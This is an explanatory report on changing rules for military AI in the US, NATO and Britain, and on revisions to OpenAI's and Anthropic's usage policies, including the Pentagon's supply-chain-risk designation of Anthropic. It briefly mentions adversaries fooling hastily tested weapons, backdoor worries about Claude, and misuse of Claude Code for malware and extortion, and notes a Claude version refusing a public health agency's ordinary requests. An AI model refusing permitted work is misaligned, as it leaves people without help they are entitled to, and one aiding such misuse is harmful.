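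However, the directive already allows for some of this. A small software update doesn't require a new review, many defensive weapons are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review if the need is urgent. The administration hasn't published a list of weapons that the review delayed or figures on how long it takes. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had written it so that it could adapt to new technology. He has an interest in defending his own work, but he was fairly relaxed about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

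Critics expect the rewrite to remove safeguards. Senator Gallego warned that weaker testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an accident could lead a host country to close a base that US forces depend on, and that an enemy who knew this might deliberately fool a hastily tested weapon into causing an accident.

The privacy group EPIC dismissed the wider memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That is a little harsh, since the memorandum holds commanders responsible for protecting those liberties. But EPIC is right that the administration replaced specific limits with general ones, at least until the new governance policy appears.

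The Pentagon's reply to such worries was not entirely accurate and would reassure the public more than its policy justifies. An official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". People usually take that phrase to mean that a person approves each attack, which the directive does not require. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further intervention. A person still decides to launch the weapon, so a human is involved in that looser sense.

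The critics have stronger evidence on the January memo and the rescinded framework, because both changes removed restrictions in writing. On the directive, they are predicting the contents of a future text. Hegseth could keep every test and speed up reviews by setting deadlines for officials or sending routine modifications to a lower level, or he could cut tests. NSPM-11 would allow him to speed up reviews with every test in place, and it doesn't clearly forbid cutting tests, although it calls for "rigorous" testing.

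### Congress tries to write the rules into law

The directive is easy to change because it isn't a statute, and some senators want to make it harder to change. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defense bill with a section on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the directive's review process into law and add detail on human judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses.

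The committee would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that it would prohibit using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States as well. Both prohibitions resemble limits in the framework that President Trump revoked five days before the vote. The memorandum can't have started the senators' efforts, though, because Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had already introduced a bill on AI and nuclear weapons on June 2. Democrats wrote most of the committee's language, and the Republican majority accepted it.

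The committee supported autonomous weapons. It told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and wanted a new command for robotic systems. But the bill's demand for supervision could cause problems. One of the main reasons to make a drone autonomous is that the enemy may jam its radio link, and an operator can't take over a drone that has lost contact. The effect of the demand would depend largely on whether an automatic shutdown counted as a sufficient fail-safe. The committee also gave more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office while the administration was asking Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

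On July 14 the Senate failed to open debate on the defense bill, by 50 votes to 46, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Democrats blocked it because they opposed the war in Iran. Those who blocked it included senators who supported its AI provisions. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, after agreeing to attach a disputed bill on voter identification.

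The defense bill had apparently not become law by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a November summary of a spending bill, still referred to the defense bill by its Senate number, and The Washington Sun reported in December that lawmakers were considering using it to tighten controls on chip exports. Even if Congress passes the bill, negotiators from the two chambers could drop or weaken the section on AI.

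### NATO and Britain

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. They cover lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias, and are close to the Pentagon's five. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes NATO as asking for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the same phrase the Pentagon used in 2020. NATO evidently built on a text that its largest member had already accepted.

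In July 2024 NATO published a revised AI strategy but kept its six principles. It cited rapid advances, including generative AI, and gave more attention to testing and to disinformation made with AI. New capabilities are a convincing explanation for the revision, because the additions concern what AI had recently become able to do. All members have to agree to a NATO text, which is a good reason to add new material without reopening settled principles.

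Britain also started with principles and added procedures later. Its June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, set out five principles and rejected weapons that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government had already promised a defense AI strategy, so the war didn't prompt this work. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a set of rules for carrying out the policy. It required defense organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI ethics, and project teams to assess ethical risks and refer serious ones upward.

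According to The Cove, Britain's wording on people's role changed from "meaningful human control" in the 2022 policy to "appropriate human oversight" in JSP 936. This probably isn't a loosening, because the 2022 policy still applies to weapons. "Oversight" sounds weaker, since a person can watch a system without being able to stop it, but JSP 936 covers all kinds of military AI, including software that orders spare parts, and nobody needs to control each order. Britain mainly needed instructions that a project manager could follow, much as Singapore's banks needed a way to test for fairness.

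### Technology, war, China and politics

New technology is only a moderately good explanation for the American changes, though officials often give it as a reason for revising military rules. The 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon by what the operator does, so it already covered a drone that picks targets with a neural network. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Noah Tan, 2026) argued for tightening the definitions instead of replacing them, and discussed Russia's V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and choose targets by itself. The V2U is a new capability, but the directive was written with that sort of weapon in mind.

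The directive is harder to apply to software that recommends targets to people. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. If a person approves each target, the weapon that hits it is not autonomous, and the software that suggested it may not count as a weapon. Yet a person who approves targets at that rate may exercise very little judgment. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. This gap is the best technical reason to revise the directive, but NSPM-11 doesn't mention it.

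Early in the Iran war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that a target list had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The public evidence doesn't show that AI caused the error. The strike brought more scrutiny to the military's use of AI and may have helped the senators who wanted limits. It does little to explain NSPM-11, which is mainly about adopting AI faster.

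The war in Ukraine has influenced how the Pentagon is organized. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when Hegseth announced the command on September 30, he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need to adapt quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders want the command to begin operating by October 2027. The leaders of a command built to change its drones quickly will have little patience for slow reviews, so the war may well affect the content of the next directive. But the war can't explain why President Trump ordered the rewrite in June 2026, more than four years after the full-scale invasion.

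Rivalry with China is always a factor in US defense policy, so it does little to explain why rules were revised on a particular date. NSPM-11 refers to "competitors" but never names China. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a program that aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger forces. The Pentagon pursued Replicator under the directive it had reissued seven months earlier, so competition with China changed what it bought without requiring new rules on autonomy.

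The remaining explanation is the change of administration. The evidence for it is unusually direct, because a president ordered the update in writing and, in the same document, revoked a predecessor's memorandum and blamed earlier administrations for delay. But party can't be the whole explanation, because the first Trump administration left the substance of Carter's directive unchanged and adopted the ethical principles that Biden's officials later wrote into it. The second Trump administration left Biden's 2024 memorandum in force for more than 16 months.

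NSPM-11's supplier clauses help to explain the delay. They include a rule against companies disabling their products and a plan for ending contracts with firms that show a "pattern of conduct", neither of which would have been needed just to speed up adoption. The clauses closely fit a dispute that had become public earlier in 2026, between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the limits on Claude. This link is an inference, because the memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but its complaint about "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" also supports it.

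## Why have AI companies changed their limits on military use?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all loosened their limits on military use since the start of 2024, largely because they wanted to work with the US government. Some also publicly cited competition with China. Google had adopted its limits in 2018 after its staff protested. Anthropic gave government customers more freedom but refused to drop two remaining restrictions, and in March 2026 the Pentagon formally labeled the company a supply chain risk. The lawsuits that followed made emails and accounts of the negotiations public, so the dispute is an unusually well-documented case of a customer pressing an AI company to change its rules.

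### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles. Most Google employees learned of the work from press reports in March 2018. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses".

In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles, with seven aims and a list of four applications that Google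 would not pursue:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so.
- Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
- Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The protest seems to have prompted the policy, because the employees had asked for a written one and got it two months later. But it wasn't the policy they had asked for, and Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The list may not even have ruled out Project Maven, since software that finds trucks in a video is not obviously a weapon. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure that the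 work would fit the principles. By December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a similar contract worth up to $9 billion, and it had not changed the list.

Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles in a blog post that didn't mention the deletion. Their two main reasons were that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles drop the specific promises on weapons and surveillance. They keep part of the old list in a softer form, promising human oversight and respect for "widely accepted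 principles of international law and human rights".

Critics saw other motives in the timing. Google made the change two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended, and on the day its parent company told investors it would spend about $75 billion that year, mostly on data centers and servers. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people. The president of the Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google had not consulted its employees or the public.

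Neither explanation is complete. Competition with China was already intense in 2023, so it doesn't explain why Google waited until February 2025. It also doesn't explain why the revision was so broad, since Google could have allowed weapons work for democratic governments and kept the ban for everyone else. The inauguration fits the date better, but President Biden had also urged the security agencies to adopt commercial AI, in the 2024 memorandum that President Trump later revoked. The critics tend to leave out Google's competitors. OpenAI had deleted its military ban a year earlier, and in November 2024 Meta opened its models to defense contractors and Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through the software firm Palantir. Google was the last of the four with a public promise not to work on weapons, and keeping it was becoming expensive. In July 2025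 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. No document shows that Google's executives had such contracts in mind, so this explanation is also an inference.

Staff had much less influence in 2025 than in 2018. Google dismissed about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. The dismissals probably discouraged another protest as large as the 2018 one over Project Maven.

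### Meta's exception

Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them themselves. Its acceptable use policy for Llama banned "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that US agencies working on national security, and their contractors, could use Llama. The contractors included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Meta extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to other allies in Europe and Asia. It kept the ban in the policies for later Llama models, so someone who read only the policy would think all military use was still forbidden.

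Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world standard, and that China was investing heavily to get ahead. Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build a military intelligence tool. Meta said the researchers had broken its policy, but it had no practical way to stop them. The ban therefore restricted companies that followed its license, such as Lockheed Martin, more than it restricted the Chinese military.

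That is a good argument for the exception, and the report may have hastened the announcement. But the report probably didn't cause the exception, because Meta named more than a dozen partners, some of which had already started work, and that would have been hard to arrange in three days. The change of administration can't have caused it either, since Meta announced the exception the day before the presidential election.

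### Anthropic's separate rules for governments

Anthropic made its exception through contracts, using a clause on government customers that has been in its public usage policy since June 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how this worked for the Pentagon. US defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

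By January 2026 the usage policy that those companies had accepted was looser than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. For example, an analyst at a private security firm who asks Claude to help break into a foreign army's network is breaking Anthropic's public policy, but a Pentagon analyst who makes the same request may be within the rules, although the public policy is the same for both.

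Versions of the same model also differed in which requests they refused. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this without rewriting its usage policy.

The Pentagon's version kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models. The Pentagon didn't treat the bans as a danger at first. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

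### The breakdown of February 2026

Law enforcement agencies already felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance before its conflict with the Pentagon, according to a Semafor report summarized in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. That conflict began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Under this pressure, Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the court record.

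Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits for different reasons in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael between December and March. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. A better model could remove that objection, and Amodei said publicly that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defense. On surveillance, he wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible", in ways that existing law doesn't address. An agency may be able to buy location records and browsing histories lawfully, and until recently it lacked the staff to combine them into a file on every citizen, but that obstacle shrinks as models improve.

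On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. Around the same time, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

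Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and, according to an undisputed account, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what the country needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act would imply that it is indispensable.

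Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defense. He signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

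### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), one designation rested on a procurement law for the military's national security systems, and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

The first law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In California, Judge Lin blocked that designation provisionally on March 26 and set it aside on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing. The government had based the designation entirely on a four-page memo by Michael, which described Claude as a black box that might contain backdoors. Judge Lin found undisputed evidence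 that Anthropic can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company, but she accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

The second law is broader because it covers manipulation by "any person". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, alone reviews designations under this law, and in April it declined to suspend Anthropic's. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a contained financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that unpredictable models and a lack of trust in the supplier could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court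 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Those two judges upheld the designation on September 25. As Bot Mutiny summarizes the opinion, they accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that motive doesn't matter under the 2018 law. They were not persuaded by the fact that Anthropic couldn't change a deployed model, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains one. They also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

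The rulings can both be right about what "supply chain risk" means, because the definitions differ, but they are much harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin relied heavily on what officials wrote at the time, including Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance", while the appeals court gave more weight to the failed negotiation. Both accounts are probably partly true. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but banning all business between the company and military contractors looks more like punishment.

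On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation stays in force until the court decides.

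### What OpenAI agreed

On the night of February 27, hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the Pentagon had accepted two principles similar to Anthropic's: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published the next day allowed the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes", the term that Anthropic had rejected.

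The difference was in how OpenAI had worded its limits. Under its contract, its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, including the 2023 version of the directive, so loosening the directive would not loosen the contract. That would matter a good deal if Hegseth issues the rewrite of the directive that the president ordered in June.

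OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It would run the models only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices, keep its own safety filters, and involve staff with security clearances. These controls may restrain the Pentagon more than a promise the supplier can't check. However, the June memorandum, NSPM-11, directs agencies to guard against this kind of control.

Critics said the surveillance clause left a gap for data that agencies buy from brokers. On March 2, three days after announcing the deal, Altman said the two sides were amending the contract. The new wording barred the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service without a further contract change. Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and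 that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The admission was embarrassing, which makes it more credible that public criticism prompted the amendment.

The word "intentionally" still leaves room for data on Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. Even so, the amended text comes close to Anthropic's limit on surveillance. If the Pentagon could accept that from OpenAI, the substance of the limit can't have been its only objection to Anthropic. OpenAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses and presented its limits as consistent with existing law, whereas Anthropic wanted restrictions that would apply even to lawful uses. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologized for the memo's tone.

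### Anthropic's public policy of November 2026

Anthropic's public weapons clause had the same wording in March and April 2026, at the height of the dispute. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, preserves that wording in its record *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*. Anthropic later rewrote the clause in a policy that took effect on November 12.

| Subject | Earlier wording | From November 12, 2026 |
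|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No producing, modifying or designing weapons or other systems meant to harm people | Also no testing them, and no developing or operating software for targeting, fire control or engagement |
| Drones and vehicles | Not named; a general ban on developing ways to deliver weapons | No putting weapons on drones, vehicles or autonomous platforms |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | No making or developing them | Also no operating, deploying or planning to deploy them |
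| Tracking people (earlier wording from June 2024) | No tracking of location, emotional state or communications without consent | Adds property, movements, online activities and associations, and covers the analysis of data already collected |
| Government contracts (earlier wording from June 2024) | Anthropic may tailor restrictions for some government customers | The same sentence, word for word |

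The new weapons clause is mostly stricter than the old one. Under the old text, a developer could have argued that a program for aiming a gun was neither a weapon nor a system designed to cause harm. The new text names such programs. Anthropic had banned weapons development since at least June 2024, though ConductAtlas' automated summary, in *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, describes the weapons provisions as new, which could suggest otherwise.

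The surveillance section is harder to date, because Anthropic also revised it in September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* said at the time that the revision only clarified the rules on law enforcement. The older text banned all official police applications except a few, such as office work and the search for missing people. The current text bans any police use that impairs civil liberties, as well as specific practices such as predictive policing and suggesting whom to arrest. It explicitly allows legal research by police and courts.

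Anthropic also added a sentence saying that its policy doesn't categorically prohibit use by any industry. A missile manufacturer can therefore use Claude for payroll but not for work on its missiles. OpenAI made a similar change in January 2024, but Anthropic also lengthened its list of banned military acts when it made its change.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published reasons for these changes. The dispute with the Pentagon is an obvious possible reason, especially for the wording on data already collected, since Amodei's worry about surveillance concerned such data. But the public policy also applies to users such as a start-up that wants to build an attack drone or a private investigator compiling a file on someone, and it doesn't govern the Pentagon's use of Claude where a contract sets other terms. Cheap armed drones and AI agents that can operate software are therefore equally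 good explanations for the new wording.

The unchanged sentence on government contracts may matter most to the military. The public policy has banned the use of Claude for "battlefield management" since June 2024, but NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organize strikes on Iran in 2026. Anthropic could negotiate a new agreement with the Pentagon, stricter or looser than the last, without changing the public policy.

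### Who should set the limits?

Supporters of the Pentagon start from democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief on the government's side. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Michael said in a court declaration that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be unworkable during a missile attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

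The best answer to the argument from democracy is that the word "lawful" leaves much of the decision to the executive, which can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress. This is a strong point, but it supports legislation more than private limits. A statute on AI surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Anthropic's contract covers only Claude, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from.

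Suppliers can also claim to know their products. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from studying how the models fail, and did not question the military's expertise in running operations. A crane manufacturer that sets a maximum load isn't usurping the customer's authority. The Pentagon can reply that it tests each new Claude model itself before using it, and that a commander may reasonably accept a risk that a manufacturer would not, for example to avoid losing a battle. That reply is fairly strong against the weapons limit but weak against the surveillance limit, because the worry there is that the model will do exactly what the agency wants.

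The two sides disagree less about whether a company may refuse to sell to the government. Thayer accepts that it may, Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon may pick its suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch to a competitor. They disagree about whether the government may also penalize a company that refuses. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to choose between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking being designated a national security threat. If the full court leaves the September ruling in place, other suppliers will have a strong reason to do as OpenAI did and write limits that add little to existing law.

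## What else makes AI companies rewrite their usage policies?

Outside military work, OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their usage policies mainly to keep up with their own products. They added most of the new restrictions in response to new abilities and known cases of misuse, and removed some older ones because users complained. Some of the wording, especially on profiling people, is there because of laws. Both companies tend to call their revisions clarifications, which is often accurate, but they have also used the word for real changes.

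### OpenAI stops approving apps in advance

OpenAI wrote its early policy for software developers, who needed its approval for their apps. In the first changelog entry, from February 2021, it clarified that it did not allow tweet and Instagram generators. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and on November 9 it stopped requiring them to register their apps and would monitor for violations instead. Three weeks later it opened ChatGPT to the public.

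In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on applications with its rules on content, and gave more detail about what it disallowed in high-risk industries. ChatGPT probably prompted the change, although OpenAI didn't mention it in the changelog. A list of acceptable kinds of app is little use for a chatbot that people can ask about anything from a rash to an eviction notice. By March the policy banned telling people whether they had a particular illness, and giving tailored legal or financial advice without review by a qualified person.

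OpenAI attributed its January 29, 2025 revision to unnamed "applicable laws". The European Union's AI Act was probably one of them, because its first prohibitions took effect four days later. By October 2025, OpenAI had banned social scoring, predicting crime from profiling alone, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. The Act prohibits much the same things and includes the same exception.

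### Did OpenAI ban medical and legal advice?

In early November 2025, social media posts and some news stories wrongly claimed that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied that this was not a new change to the terms and that the model's behavior had not changed.

The claim came from a clause in the policy that took effect on October 29. It bans tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, without the "appropriate involvement" of a licensed professional. OpenAI's previous policy had already banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the provider disclosed the use of AI. The new clause was looser in some ways. It no longer named financial advice or required disclosure, and "appropriate involvement" could mean less than a review. The change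 also wasn't sudden, since a printout shows that OpenAI had posted the new policy by October 3.

The misreading was understandable, though. The old clause was in the rules for people building products with OpenAI's models, whereas the changelog described the October text as a "universal set of policies". Someone who read the October text literally could conclude that they had to involve a doctor before asking ChatGPT about their own rash.

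OpenAI's next version, effective November 20, 2026, rules out that reading. It bans "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind without a licensed professional. A start-up that sells a chatbot for diagnosing rashes needs a licensed professional, but people who ask the chatbot questions don't break the rule. The confusion in 2025 probably prompted the new wording, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

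OpenAI also banned stating or implying that an AI holds professional credentials. California had passed a law in October 2025 that forbids AI products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. The law likely influenced OpenAI's clause because the prohibited conduct is so similar, although the clause covers every profession, not only health care.

### OpenAI's other changes of 2026

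OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the new rules on high-stakes uses as a clarification, but they look more like an expansion. The 2025 text required human review before anyone automated high-stakes "decisions" in areas such as housing, credit and medicine. The 2026 text covers "actions", including transactions and submissions. An AI agent that files a tenant's response to an eviction suit may not decide anything about the tenant, but the filing could lead to the tenant losing their home. In 2025, OpenAI released agents that could fill in forms and make purchases, so a new capability explains this change well.

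Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI gave developers a set of policies on matters such as harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges and violent roleplay. The November usage policy covers the same subjects, but the March release need not be their source, because the October 2025 policy already covered them all. A lawsuit may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to give minors such a detailed section in 2025. In August of that year, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. However, the lawsuit had nothing to do with several items in the section, such as age-restricted goods.

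OpenAI also added a section on using its models to train competing ones. Its terms of use already banned this, but the usage policy now spells out what the ban covers. A company may not use OpenAI's models to write practice tasks for a competing model, grade that model's answers or select its training data, even if someone else does the training. OpenAI says the reason is safety, because a model trained on another's outputs can acquire that model's abilities without its safeguards. That's a real concern, but the rule also protects OpenAI's business. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. That fits what the new section covers, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI added the section 21 months later.

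Finally, OpenAI brought back some of the advance approval it dropped in 2022. It now requires permission for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for ordinary apps that only use a model. OpenAI gives no reason, but a middleman can make it harder to see who is using a model and to cut off their access.

### Anthropic's rules tighten and loosen in 2024

Anthropic renamed its Acceptable Use Policy the Usage Policy in a version that took effect on June 6, 2024. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* presents the change alongside an iPhone app, a plan for business teams and the opening of Claude.ai to users in the EU. These launches are a reasonable explanation for why the new version includes more detail about whom it covers.

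The disclosure requirements that the article also mentions as new were only partly new. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already required businesses that used Claude to help with legal, medical or financial advice to tell their customers, and to have a qualified professional review that advice. Businesses also had to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot. In 2024 Anthropic extended such duties to more areas, including insurance and school admissions.

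Anthropic loosened other rules without mentioning them in the article. The 2023 policy had barred businesses from automating decisions about who gets a loan, a job or a home. In 2024 Anthropic moved these decisions to its list of high-risk uses, which it allowed if a qualified professional reviewed each decision. It also removed its ban on gambling and sports betting.

The 2024 policy was much stricter on politics. The earlier ban on campaigning and lobbying had appeared under prohibited business uses, but the new one applied to everyone and covered advocacy for any political "issue or position". A parent who asked Claude for help with a letter supporting a school tax was arguably breaking the rules. The approaching US presidential election is a plausible reason for the caution.

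European law probably influenced the 2024 text too. Anthropic banned sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March, lists the same traits in the same order. Anthropic gave EU users access to Claude.ai that May.

### Complaints and cyberattacks in 2025

Anthropic relaxed its political rules in the usage policy that took effect on September 15, 2025. It said users had reported that its broad 2024 ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new policy banned only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters. Anthropic's explanation is specific and closely matches the change, and the complaints are easy to believe because the earlier ban was so broad.

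Anthropic tightened its rules on cyberattacks at the same time. It had banned malware and unauthorized access to computers since at least 2023, but it now gave them their own section. It cited its agents, such as the coding tool Claude Code, and a March 2025 misuse report that described a novice using Claude to develop malware. Twelve days after announcing the new policy, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations. The policy announcement hadn't mentioned that case, but the company may well have known about it while revising the policy.

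Anthropic supplemented its usage policy with a help page that gives examples for agents. A copy titled *Using agents according to our usage policy* lists misuses such as reporting people in bulk through abuse-reporting systems and logging in to someone else's account with their stored credentials. Neither requires much technical skill, but an agent can do either one thousands of times.

Anthropic also named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in its policy. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* pointed out that the company's announcement didn't highlight this change. The clause, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* preserves, also covers high-yield explosives and changes that help a weapon evade detection or medical treatment. The old ban on weapons was already broad enough to include all this. But in May 2025 Anthropic had released Claude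 Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make such weapons, and this is the most likely reason for the more specific wording.

In the last major change, Anthropic said that its requirements for high-risk uses applied only when consumers would see the model's output, and not to dealings between businesses. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it left a gap, because an employer that screens résumés with Claude may never show the output to the applicants it affects.

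### Anthropic's version of November 12, 2026
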